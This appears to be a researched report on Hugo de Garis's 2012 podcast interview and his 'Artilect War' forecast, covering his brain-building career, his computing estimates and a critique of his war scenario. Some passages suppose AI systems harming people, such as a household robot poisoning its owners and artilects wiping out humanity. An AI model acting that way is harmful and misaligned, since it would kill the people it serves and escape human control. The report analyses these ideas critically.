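# Hugo de Garis on Singularity 1 on 1: the Artilect War forecast

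## What was the interview, and who was speaking?

*Hugo de Garis on AI: Are We Building Gods or Terminators?* is a 90-minute interview from a June 2012 episode of the podcast Singularity 1 on 1. The host, Nikola Danaylov, spoke over Skype with Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains and had retired in 2010. De Garis was known mainly for forecasting that, late in the 21st century, people would fight a war that would kill billions over whether to build machines far more intelligent than themselves.

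Records of the publication date differ by a day. Danaylov's episode post, *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), is dated June 27, as is the episode's entry in the feed of the podcast, now called Singularity.FM. An archived copy of the video from Singularity 1 on 1 (2012) lists an upload date of June 26. The conversation took place earlier, "a few weeks ago" in Danaylov's words.

The site has one interview with de Garis. The only other entry under his name is Danaylov's *Singularity or Bust* (2013), a post presenting a 45-minute documentary of the same title. Its director, Raj Dye, spent the summer of 2009 following de Garis and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel around Hong Kong and Xiamen. In 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation posted a different 90-minute interview with de Garis, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*

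According to the episode page, Danaylov and de Garis discussed how de Garis came to AI, Moore's law (the doubling of chip density every year or two), the hardware and software that machine intelligence would need, and why leading experts often miss what is coming. They also discussed Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations. The last topic listed is the technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, and whether humanity would survive a fast or a slow approach to it. Neither the post nor the archived video has a transcript, so this report takes de Garis's arguments from his own writings and does not quote him from the recording.

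Danaylov was born in Bulgaria, lives in Toronto and has a master's degree in political science from York University, according to his site, Singularity Weblog. He credits his interest in the subject to *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the rise of machine intelligence to go well. In a fund-raising post of September 2012, Danaylov reported over 90 episodes, 70 of them interviews, and more than 260,000 audio downloads. The show was small but had a committed audience, and Danaylov had long wanted to interview de Garis.

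### The forecast and its vocabulary

De Garis coined most of the terms he used in his argument. An *artilect*, from "artificial intellect", is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent, a figure based on estimates of future computing capacity. A *Cosmist*, from "cosmos", wants people to build artilects. A *Terran*, from the Latin for earth, opposes building them because they might destroy humanity. A *Cyborgist* wants to become an artilect by adding machine parts to the brain. *Species dominance* is the question of whether humans should remain the most intelligent species on Earth. *Gigadeath* means billions of deaths, the toll de Garis expects from any major war late this century.

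De Garis forecasts that technology will make artilects possible during this century and that humanity will then split over whether to build them, with Cosmists in favor and Terrans opposed. He predicts that the two sides will fight the Artilect War in the second half of the century and that billions of people will die.

Both sides in the Artilect War are human. De Garis also takes seriously the danger of robots hunting people, which the episode's title suggests by mentioning Terminators. He calls this a "species dominance war" and thinks humans would have no chance of winning one. In his forecast, the Terrans attack the Cosmists to prevent that war.

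The episode's title resembles the slogan that closes the first chapter of the 2001 draft: "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" De Garis wrote that he was a Cosmist at heart and would think it a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built artilects, though in public he warned of the dangers as a Terran would. The thought of going down in history as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him, which he explained by mentioning that his second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. He kept building anyway because he thought near-human machine intelligence was decades off and stopping in 2001 would be premature.

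### Twenty years of brain building

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947. He took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, left Australia for England, and then worked in the computer industry in Belgium. He became bored with that work, went back to university at 40, and earned a doctorate in Brussels in 1991. His thesis work contains the method he used for the rest of his career.

De Garis started with a neural network, a set of simulated brain cells that pass signals to one another. His had 16 cells, each connected to itself and all the others, for a total of 256 connections. Each connection had a weight that strengthened or weakened the signal. With 8 bits per weight, a string of 2,048 ones and zeros described the whole network. He would generate a hundred or so strings at random, build the network that each one described, and use its output to move a pair of stick legs on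 a screen. He then measured how far the legs walked. He copied the strings that produced the best walkers, occasionally flipping bits, and swapped segments between parents. He discarded the other strings. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked well.

This is *evolutionary engineering*, in which the engineer generates variants, tests them and breeds from the best instead of specifying how the system works. The engineer needs a way to score the result but does not need to understand it, which de Garis regarded as the great strength of the approach. It is also one reason the Terrans in his forecast are afraid, since nobody can predict what a mind built this way will do.

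De Garis reasoned that if one network could produce one behavior, thousands of them wired together might amount to a brain, but his computer could handle only about a dozen. In 1992 an engineer at George Mason University told him about field-programmable gate arrays, chips that rewire themselves according to a string of bits sent by the user. De Garis saw that he could evolve the string, so that the breeding would run at the speed of electronics. He called the idea "evolvable hardware" and promoted it until it had its own conferences. He describes himself as the father of the field.

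In 1993 he took the idea to ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, as the CAM-Brain project. The name refers to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. The networks were to grow in these grids. *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, his abstract for a talk at George Mason University, gives the original aim as a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. When he announced that aim, most researchers worked with tens or hundreds of neurons, and colleagues laughed at him.

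*An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a machine with 72 programmable chips that could evolve a network of about a thousand neurons in roughly a second. It could store 64,000 such modules, some 75 million neurons in all, and run them fast enough to control a robot. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, had built it for de Garis on a tight budget, using untested chips that the manufacturer was taking off the market. The plan was to have a robot kitten running around the laboratory in about two years, with hundreds of behaviors and a brain of 64,000 modules.

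De Garis's group did not finish the brain by its 2001 deadline. Early that year, four of the machines existed, and the group was still evolving modules one at a time, including one that detected whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules did not evolve as intended, and de Garis had no theory to explain why; he called the work "a black art". "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off to people," he admitted. He consoled himself that 75 million neurons was only one order of magnitude short of a billion, but 75 million was the capacity of the machine. Nobody had yet wired even tens of modules into a working system, so the project was much further from its goal than his comparison suggested.

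Labor was a large part of the trouble. Fast hardware had sped up the evolution of the modules, but people still had to design the brain by hand, connection by connection. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of human thought for each module, to decide what it should do and how to score it, and concluded that the kitten's brain would need a team of 16. But the head of de Garis's group in Kyoto had a policy of one person per project.

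De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in 2000, and won a million-dollar grant from the Brussels government for a robot brain. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. He spent the next five years at Utah State University and then went to China, where he tried again on a larger scale. The China-Brain Project at Xiamen University began in 2008 with 3 million RMB over four years and a plan for 15,000 evolved modules. By October of that year, the budget was 10.5 million RMB, about 20 people were involved, and the plan had grown to between 10,000 and 50,000 modules controlling a two-legged robot.

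The results at that point were modest. De Garis, Zhou and colleagues reported in *The China-Brain Project* that a network had learned to pick out one person's face from nine photographs, three of that person and three each of two others, and then recognized the same person in new pictures. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. The team had decided to use the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements instead of evolving its own, and had not yet built the first "micro-brain", of about a dozen modules. De Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*, still described a brain of tens of thousands of modules as the aim. By then de Garis had retired, with a year of the project left. The biography on the episode page describes him as "building" China's first artificial brain and does not mention a finished one.

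The man Danaylov interviewed had first-hand knowledge of programmable chips and evolved networks, but a poor record on dates. In the 2001 draft, de Garis hoped that readers who thought him a crank would at least allow that he was "a competent crank". He answered doubts based on his record by saying that even if he failed to build a brain, others would succeed. That is a fair defence, since the case for artilects depends on what computers and neuroscience can eventually do, and a missing robot kitten doesn't refute it. By the same reasoning, though, his laboratory work does little to support the forecast. Experience with detecting the movement of a line gives no special insight into a godlike intellect, which is far more advanced, let alone into how nations would react to one.

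De Garis had also campaigned in the 1980s for what he called men's liberation and, by his own count, appeared in the media over 150 times in half a dozen countries. He wrote that this had taught him he could push a new ideology to the press, and that he was now doing the same for Cosmism.

### The forecast before 2012

The forecast was 23 years old by the time of the interview. De Garis first published on the theme as a doctoral student, in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for *AI Magazine*. He wrote a companion piece in May 1989, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which appeared in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* and already has most of the forecast's structure. In it, Cosmists face "Terras", as he then called them, in a conflict of "planetary and military scale". The paper doesn't estimate how many people would die in that conflict, and mentions billions of deaths only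 in a comparison with nuclear war. De Garis also defined "artilect" differently then, as a machine that experiments on its own structure, so that nobody can be sure its attitude to humans will last. He accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but said he did not mean those.

The idea reached a wider public in 1997 through an interview in *Wired*, which the programmer Hal Finney summarized for a mailing list that August. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) uses the Terrans' final name and describes the Cosmists fleeing into space to build their machines while the Terrans pursue them "with intent to destroy". Finney remarked that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million neurons, seemed to have "a ways to go before his machines take over".

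De Garis's forecast included a death toll by 1999, when a post to the same archive, *Artilects & stuff*, quoted him as saying that a war killing billions was "almost inevitable" before the century ended. The essay with Korkin is mostly about chips and kittens, and discusses gigadeath only in its last paragraph. The 2001 draft of his book gave the Cosmists and the Terrans a chapter each, and the finished book came out in 2005. In March 2008 he presented the argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought, at the University of Memphis. His conference paper, *The Artilect War* (De Garis, 2008), is eleven pages long and cites only his own book.

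The main addition by then was a third camp. In the 2001 draft, de Garis had discussed merging with machines mainly as a proposed way to escape the conflict, which he called naive. In the 2008 paper, he treated people who wanted to merge as a camp equal to the other two, named them "Cyborgs", and set out their arguments, though he still expected the Terrans to treat them as the enemy. His confidence had risen since 1989, but unevenly. He wrote in the 2008 abstract that the war "will kill not millions but billions of people", but a few pages later he wrote that it "may" happen, and then that it was "likely".

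When Danaylov interviewed him in 2012, de Garis was 64 and had gone back to mathematics and physics, recording graduate-level lectures at home and posting them free on YouTube. He was also advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance, due in 2013. He had wanted such a film since at least 2001 and expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014.

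## Why did de Garis think godlike machines could be built?

De Garis based his case for artilects on how much information matter could process. He estimated that if every atom in a lump of matter did useful work, the lump could handle enormously more bits a second than a human brain does.

### Counting bits

In the 2008 paper, de Garis estimated that the brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits a second. He started with about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, each connected to roughly 10,000 others, and assumed that each of the resulting 10¹⁵ connections signals at up to 10 bits a second. For the machine, he extended Moore's law until a single atom stores a bit, which he expected by about 2020, and assumed that each atom could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. A handheld object built this way would flip about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. An asteroid-sized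 one would flip about 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

De Garis liked to make the same point with sand, writing in *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (2012) that a cubic millimeter of it has a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the computing capacity of a human brain. A cubic millimeter of quartz contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, so on his assumptions the multiple is closer to eight quintillion. A grain a tenth of a millimeter wide has a thousandth of that volume and would still have eight quadrillion times the brain's capacity.

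| Object | Parts that switch | Switches per part per second | Total per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Sand grain 0.1 mm wide | 8 × 10¹⁶ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cubic millimeter of sand | 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Handheld object | 10²⁵ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid about 1 km wide | 10³⁷ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

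De Garis was careless with his arithmetic. He put the number of atoms in a handheld object at a trillion trillion, which gives 10³⁹ flips a second rather than 10⁴⁰. The larger total is about right, however, because an apple has about 10²⁵ atoms. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, De Garis (2001) gave the asteroid 10⁵⁵ flips a second, but the number of atoms he stated there implies 10⁵¹. These errors make no difference when the gap is 24 orders of magnitude.

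De Garis's choice of brain estimate doesn't matter much either. In a piece on the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina to about 100 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain, but allowed that a finer-grained emulation might need a lot more. His 100 trillion is a hundred times lower than de Garis's figure, though in a different unit, and using it would only widen the gap.

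The physics is respectable too. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum energy for flipping a bit, equal to πħ/2 divided by the time the flip takes, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A flip lasting one femtosecond needs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is close to the energies that bind atoms into molecules, so ordinary matter could not switch much faster without breaking apart. Lloyd assumed that a kilogram contains 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and also arrived at 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But he warned that engineers may never reach such limits, partly because of the time needed to move data in and out. He estimated that reading and rewriting a memory of 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits a second would take about 10,000 years.

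De Garis thought even these numbers were far too small, because artilects would be quantum computers. A register of N quantum bits can be in a blend of all 2ᴺ strings of ones and zeros at once, and in the 2001 draft he treated this as 2ᴺ times the computing capacity. This is a mistake, because measuring the register gives only one of those strings. A quantum computer therefore has an exponential advantage only on problems whose structure makes the wrong answers cancel out, such as factoring large numbers, and nobody has shown that thinking is such a problem.

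### Getting rid of the heat

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer discovered in the 1960s that computers give off heat when they erase information. For example, an AND gate receives two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs went in. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Each lost bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An apple-sized object erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 100 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis wrote that such circuits would explode.

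His solution was reversible computing, in which every step keeps enough information to undo it. Lloyd describes a suitable gate with three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which are preserved so that the inputs can be recovered.

Landauer gave up on the idea of a machine that kept every intermediate result because it would soon run out of memory, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In 1973 his younger colleague Charles Bennett showed that the machine could run the calculation forward, copy the answer, and then run everything backward to the starting state. This takes about twice as long and erases almost nothing. De Garis ranked heatless computing among the greatest scientific discoveries of the 20th century. Engineers make chips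 flat largely because a solid block of today's circuits would melt. Without heat they could build blocks of any size, which is how de Garis went from a handheld machine to an asteroid-sized one.

He went too far in saying there would be no heat and no limit to size. Real components make errors, and a computer has to erase bits to correct them, as Lloyd pointed out. By the formula above, the handheld machine would give off 30 watts, about as much as a laptop, if it made one error in every 10¹⁸ operations. Bigger machines are harder to cool, since correcting errors produces heat throughout the volume and the heat can escape only through the surface.

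The technology is also at an early stage, and the chips people can buy still erase bits. Science News, in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, reported that Ice River, a reversible chip the startup Vaire tested in August 2025, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's early chips as proof of concept.

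### From switching to thinking

A high rate of switching does not make matter intelligent. Lloyd argued in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all physical systems register and process information, so the atoms in ordinary sand already flip bits, but sand doesn't think because the flips aren't organized into a useful computation. De Garis's totals are an upper limit on what engineers could do with matter if they knew how to organize it.

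In the 2001 essay, de Garis conceded that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and called them prerequisites. In the 2008 paper, he noted that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's bit rate but still far from intelligent. He thought building intelligent machines also required knowing how the brain uses its circuits. He expected molecule-sized robots to find this out by exploring living brains, and engineers to build each discovery into their machines. In the 2001 draft, he mentioned that some people expected scanners to resolve individual connections between neurons by about 2020, which would let engineers take a shortcut by copying a whole brain into a computer and experimenting on it.

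When colleagues accused de Garis of assuming that hardware was enough, he answered that evolution had already assembled molecules into intelligent, conscious creatures, so it can be done. This is a good argument that machines could be as intelligent as people, at least for anyone who thinks the brain works by ordinary physics, but it does not show that anything smarter is possible.

De Garis thought godlike machines could be built partly because electronics are much faster than brains. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of meters a second at most, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. By his calculation, a machine with a design no better than the human brain's could therefore do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. Laboratory experiments would not speed up to match, but the argument is strong because it does not depend on a new theory of intelligence.

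He also proposed that scientists compare Einstein's brain with ordinary ones, find the features that go with higher intelligence, such as more connections per neuron, plot them against IQ and extend the line. He had no such data, and the trend might level off just beyond the best human brains. The "trillions of trillions" is a ratio between two amounts of hardware, and he had no way of converting it into a difference in intelligence. His case is therefore much stronger for very fast minds than for godlike ones.

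### Evolving what nobody can design

Even if engineers fully understood the brain, they would have to wire up a quadrillion connections. De Garis saw no way for people to do this by design, so he expected them to use evolutionary engineering, the method behind his own brain-building projects. Engineers also couldn't place a trillion trillion atoms one at a time, so the machine would have to grow from coded instructions, as an embryo grows from DNA. He called this process "embryofacture". Engineers would breed strings of artificial DNA as he had bred strings of bits. Each string would grow into a molecular blob, and tiny robots would score how close the blob came to the shape or function the engineers wanted.

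An engineer evolving a system needs only a score of its performance, so the system can be more complex than anything a person could design. De Garis and Korkin made this point about evolved circuits, and de Garis called it "complexity independence".

De Garis thought a patient engineer could trace how one evolved module worked but would learn little that helped in designing another. He expected advanced artilects to keep evolving parts of themselves at electronic speed, and he doubted that even they would understand their own behavior. He therefore thought nobody could predict what they would do.

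De Garis passed over a weakness in the method, which is that it needs a score. Anyone can measure how far a pair of stick legs walked, but nobody knows how to grade an intellect far above their own. His conclusion that prediction is impossible is also too strong. People predict what dogs and other people will do without knowing how the neurons work, and an engineer who has tested a module can usually rely on it in similar conditions. But the engineer can't rule out surprises in untested conditions. This weaker claim is enough for de Garis's purpose, because a machine much smarter than its makers would constantly put them in such conditions.

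### How engineers built strong AI

De Garis's forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 did not come true, though it was a reasonable extrapolation when he made it. Lloyd also wrote that two more decades of Moore's law would take computers to the atomic scale, but he added that it is a law of human ingenuity, not of nature. A one-terabyte microSD card, among the densest storage on sale in 2020, holds 8 × 10¹² bits in roughly 10²² atoms, which is more than a billion atoms per bit. Reaching one atom per bit would take 30 more doublings, or 60 years at one every two years. Physicists had already stored bits on single atoms in the laboratory, so it is physically possible, but no manufacturer can do it in bulk.

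Engineers built strong AI anyway, by training large neural networks on conventional chips. A language model starts with random weights and predicts what comes next in a passage of text. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have improved the prediction, then adjusts all the weights at once. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. De Garis's method changed bits at random and kept the changes that helped, which works for a string of 2,048 bits but would be far too slow for hundreds of billions of weights.

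AI developers also didn't have to copy the brain's circuits or spell out what words mean. Today's models begin training with nothing like a dictionary. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983, like most people in AI, that humans would have to build those meanings into the machine.

Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributed the progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025. A brain running at de Garis's 10¹⁶ bits a second would take about 300 years to reach that count, though the comparison is loose because each computer operation involves many bit flips. heise online, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, said AI had progressed most in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and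 autonomous operation. It also noted that in early 2026 the same systems could still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

De Garis thought engineers would need atomic-scale hardware and a detailed science of the brain, and he was wrong about both. His mistake is a reason to distrust his dates, but it also makes machines that far surpass people look easier to build than he supposed. Engineers have come this far with chips that use only a tiny fraction of the capacity that physics allows, so the hardware could still improve a great deal.

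His point about unpredictability doesn't depend on random mutation, so it also applies to networks that are trained rather than evolved. In both cases, engineers choose a score, let an automatic process find the weights, and end up with a system they can test but only partly understand.

In the 2026 interview that the Lifeboat Foundation posted, de Garis was impressed by current AI and still expected minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours. He suggested that computing might go beyond nanotech to femtotech, or engineering at the scale of the atomic nucleus. That would increase computing power by further orders of magnitude, but nobody yet knows how much more intelligent it would make machines.

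## Why did he expect a war and not a political settlement?

De Garis thought the two sides could not settle by splitting what they were fighting over, which is how most political disputes end. In the 2001 draft, he admitted that most people would feel some sympathy for both camps and that he had drawn the division starkly "for dramatic effect". But he insisted that governments would eventually have to say yes or no to building artilects. Anyone who wanted to say no would have to do so before the machines became much smarter than the police, because nobody could enforce a ban after that.

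### What the three camps want

De Garis's main argument for the Cosmists is about scale. People live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, and they will never see or understand most of it. Artilects could live indefinitely, leave the Earth and learn how the universe works. De Garis asked readers to imagine an alien who came here three billion years ago and altered the DNA of every bacterium so that nothing larger could ever evolve. There would have been no plants, no animals and no Beethoven's Ninth. He reasoned that if this would have been a tragedy, even though larger creatures went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers, then stopping at human beings would be one too. The analogy understates the risk the Cosmists accept, because bacteria survived and still thrive, while humans might not survive at all.

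He also expected Cosmism to work as a religion. Most Cosmists would regard the traditional faiths as superstition but would still want something to revere, and an artilect would be a god that engineers could build. He thought this would make them as fanatical as earlier believers, citing the Crusades.

His other two arguments concern why the work would be hard to stop, whatever anyone believed. By the time the public became afraid, artificial brains would be the world's largest industry, and millions of people would depend on it for a living. The American and Chinese militaries would each fear falling behind the other in robot soldiers. Weapons researchers who became alarmed would resign, leaving the laboratories to the Cosmists.

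This momentum is the most believable part of the Cosmist case, but in one respect it makes a war less likely. Governments can regulate or compensate a company that wants profits, and they can sign a treaty with a rival that wants parity, but they have few such options with a believer. De Garis's forecast therefore depended on believers running the industry. He had met chief executives at Davos, was struck by their egos, and guessed that most heads of brain-building companies would become Cosmists because it suited their interests. But people who adopt a creed for that reason tend to drop it when their interests change.

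The Terrans' first argument is self-defense. De Garis compared them to someone who shoots a burglar to stop him from killing their family. Because nobody can predict what an evolved machine will do, nobody can quantify the danger, and the Terrans would therefore refuse the risk outright. They would also be revolted by the thought of their own children turning into something alien. Their best argument is that the Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of billions of people who had never agreed to it. Moving the experiment into space would not help if the artilects could come back.

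The argument about consent holds even if the risk is small, but it justifies a ban, inspections and arrests long before it justifies killing millions of people. Courts accept self-defense when the threat is immediate and nothing milder would work, and a research program of unknown danger hardly meets that standard.

The Cyborgists want to become gods themselves rather than watch someone else build them. Some also hope to escape the choice, because if everyone became an artilect, no Terrans would be left to object. But de Garis expected that the spread of cyborgs would only make the Terrans strike sooner.

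De Garis did not take a side for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose. He then declared himself a Cosmist, and he admitted picking the two names to flatter his own side. In his February 2001 essay, he wrote that the extinction of humanity would matter less than never seeing artilects born, and added, "This sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms". He was less sure in the book draft, where he asked himself whether he would carry on if he knew for certain that billions would die. His "cold Cosmist side" would, but the rest of him was repelled, and he left the question open.

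### From household robots to a first strike

De Garis gave his clearest account of how the war would begin in the 2008 paper. In it, household robots get smarter every year, and their owners begin to wonder how smart they will become. A debate that had occupied a few technologists spreads to the public, and political parties form around the three camps. As the gap in intelligence between robots and people narrows, alarm turns into panic, and extremists assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down factories. The Terrans then seize control of the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and begin a purge, intending to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgists. But the Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, retaliate at once with late 21st-century weapons.

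The first of these steps had a small real-life precedent. After some of his talks, people told de Garis that he deserved to be killed if he continued. He would answer that they were among the first Terrans.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis did foresee a political settlement, but he thought it would fail because a few hundred determined people could evade it. After a disaster, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or a stock market crash, the public would demand limits, and the United Nations would try to ban machines above a certain intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry, such as Japan, would resist at first, but probably every government would eventually adopt the Terran position. The Cosmists would then set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and develop weapons there, such as artificial plagues that destroy human brains.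 When the Terrans found the colony, each side would be able to devastate the other.

He compared this standoff to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, an awkward comparison because that balance held. He didn't explain why this one would fail and wrote only, "Imagine now that a war does break out."

The better explanation is his argument about timing. He gave the Terrans at least an even chance of beating other humans and no chance of beating advanced artilects, so their position gets worse every year they wait. The Cosmists could promise to stop at a safe level, but if they broke the promise later, the Terrans would be too weak to punish them, so the promise means little now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and recognize it as a cause of wars in which a declining power attacks a rising one. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they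 arm in case the Terrans attack, which gives the Terrans another reason to attack.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that the side with artilects would win such a war almost immediately. De Garis reported this objection in his article *The Coming Artilect War* and used it to support his own forecast. He argued that if Kurzweil is right about what happens once artilects exist, the Terrans have to attack during the "window of opportunity" when both sides are still about equally intelligent.

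A war also requires enough time for people to form parties and raise armies. De Garis called the period between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the explosion of their intelligence "climbing time". He wrote that if it lasted less than about five years, there would be no Artilect War, although artilects might still attack people. He expected it to last at least ten years and to begin no earlier than 2030.

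The commitment problem is easier to solve if each side can check what the other is doing. De Garis worried that someone might one day build an artilect in a basement, in which case only a police state could enforce a ban. Inspectors would have a much better chance if the work required huge, conspicuous facilities. The case for striking first therefore depends on how easily artilects can be built in secret, which de Garis never settled. Despite his worry about basements, he gave the Cosmists an asteroid in his scenario because he doubted that isolated individuals on Earth could get the equipment.

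### Would a first strike save lives?

De Garis's Terrans justify the purge on the grounds that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking the lives of everyone on Earth. Suppose the purge kills 5 million people in a world of 8 billion and removes all danger from artilects. It then saves lives on average if the chance of extinction without it is above 5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.06%. Someone who thinks artilects are even slightly dangerous could accept this argument.

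But de Garis also predicted that the Cosmists would retaliate and that billions would die. If the war kills 3 billion people, the strike is worth it only if the chance of extinction is above about 38%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the purge turns into such a war raises the threshold from 0.06% to nearly 4%.

| What the Terrans expect from a strike | Average deaths | Break-even risk, counting 8 billion living people | Break-even risk, also counting 100 billion future people |
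|---|---|---|---|
| A purge with no retaliation | 5 million | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| A 10% chance of full-scale war | 305 million | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| A certain full-scale war | 3 billion | 38% | 2.8% |

His forecast thus undercuts the Terrans' reason for starting the war. If they believe him, they should expect the war to be a catastrophe and hold back unless they think extinction is quite likely. They might still attack because they expect to win quickly, a mistake leaders have often made. The Artilect War would then be a blunder, which is possible, but it would not follow from the "relentless" logic that de Garis claimed.

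The Terrans could rescue their argument by counting future people, as the last column shows. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, whereas the survivors of a war could rebuild. With 100 billion future people included, even a war that is certain to happen is worth fighting if it removes a 3% risk of extinction. De Garis's Terrans talk about the survival of the species, so they probably would count future people. But the Cosmists can use the same method. De Garis valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion humans, and at that value almost any number of deaths is acceptable.

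De Garis expected new Cosmists to try again a few decades after each defeat, perhaps several times, until they won. All these thresholds assume instead that a successful strike ends the danger. On his view, billions of people would die and the Terrans would only delay the Cosmists' victory.

### Where the billions come from

De Garis estimated the war's death toll by plotting the deaths in earlier wars (1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second) and extending the curve to the late 21st century.

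Between 1815 and 1945, his figures for deaths in major wars grew by a factor of 50 to 100, doubling every 20 to 23 years. At the same rate, a major war in 2080 would kill between 3 and 12 billion people. The lower curve gives 22 million deaths for 1918, which fits the First World War well. The upper estimate for 2080 may exceed the number of people alive then.

Three data points that de Garis picked himself are very little evidence for a forecast. He left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. The lower curve gives about 4 million for that year. With the Taiping war included, the death tolls of the deadliest wars show no growth between 1864 and 1918. His starting figure of 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars is also low. Many historians put the toll at several million, and starting from 5 million cuts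 the forecast for 2080 to between 0.5 and 2.2 billion. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, though by now the lower curve would give more than 500 million deaths for a major war.

The long peace among the great powers doesn't prove that the next big war would be small. Nuclear weapons might already be able to kill billions, mostly through famine, which is a much better reason to fear gigadeath than the graph. The graph concerns only how many people would die in a major war, not whether people would fight one over artilects.

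### The votes

De Garis's evidence that people would split came from his own lectures. At the end, he usually asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of their wiping people out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes ranged from 40/60 to 60/40. At first he suspected that people were new to the subject and voting more or less at random. He then described the horrors of gigadeath more vividly and gave the Terrans better arguments, but the votes stayed close to even.

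These audiences were hardly typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, at least sometimes in computer science departments, and had just listened to a speaker who found the prospect thrilling. Raising a hand also committed them to nothing.

In a national survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should never be built or should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the result is far from an even split.

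Many of the 64% don't belong to either of de Garis's camps. Terrans want artilects never to exist and Cosmists accept the risk, so someone who wants to wait for proof of safety is neither. De Garis's yes-or-no question didn't allow this answer, which is the obvious basis for a political settlement. He would have replied that nobody can prove an evolved mind safe, so waiting for proof means waiting forever. That may be true, but the public could still agree to wait.

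He also read too much into the evenly split lecture votes. In the 2008 paper, he wrote that they would make the war more bitter, yet he had noticed that most people were torn, as he was. A country where most people can see both sides is in much less danger than one where half the people hate the other half. In the 2001 draft, he also expected the great majority to side with the Terrans once the threat became real, in which case the votes hardly matter.

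### Leaving Earth or merging with machines

In the paper he wrote in 1989, de Garis suggested that the Cosmists could avoid the war by leaving. Whole populations of Cosmist scientists would move to a distant planet, build their artilects and "suffer the consequences". But he added that some Terran politicians would refuse, because the artilects might return.

Hans Moravec was more hopeful. According to Finney's 1997 summary, he thought that machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time while their abilities matured. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco imagined a friendlier separation, in which the Cosmists migrate to the stars and leave an embassy behind for any Terrans who want to follow. He was confident that the Cosmists would not start a war, because people are becoming kinder, even to animals. Abbott described and criticized this view in *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (2012),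 a week before Danaylov's episode appeared. He answered that modern societies have merely moved the cruelty into slaughterhouses, and that recent centuries give good reason to fear people who believe in progress. Neither argument addresses de Garis's main worry, since in his scenario the Terrans attack first.

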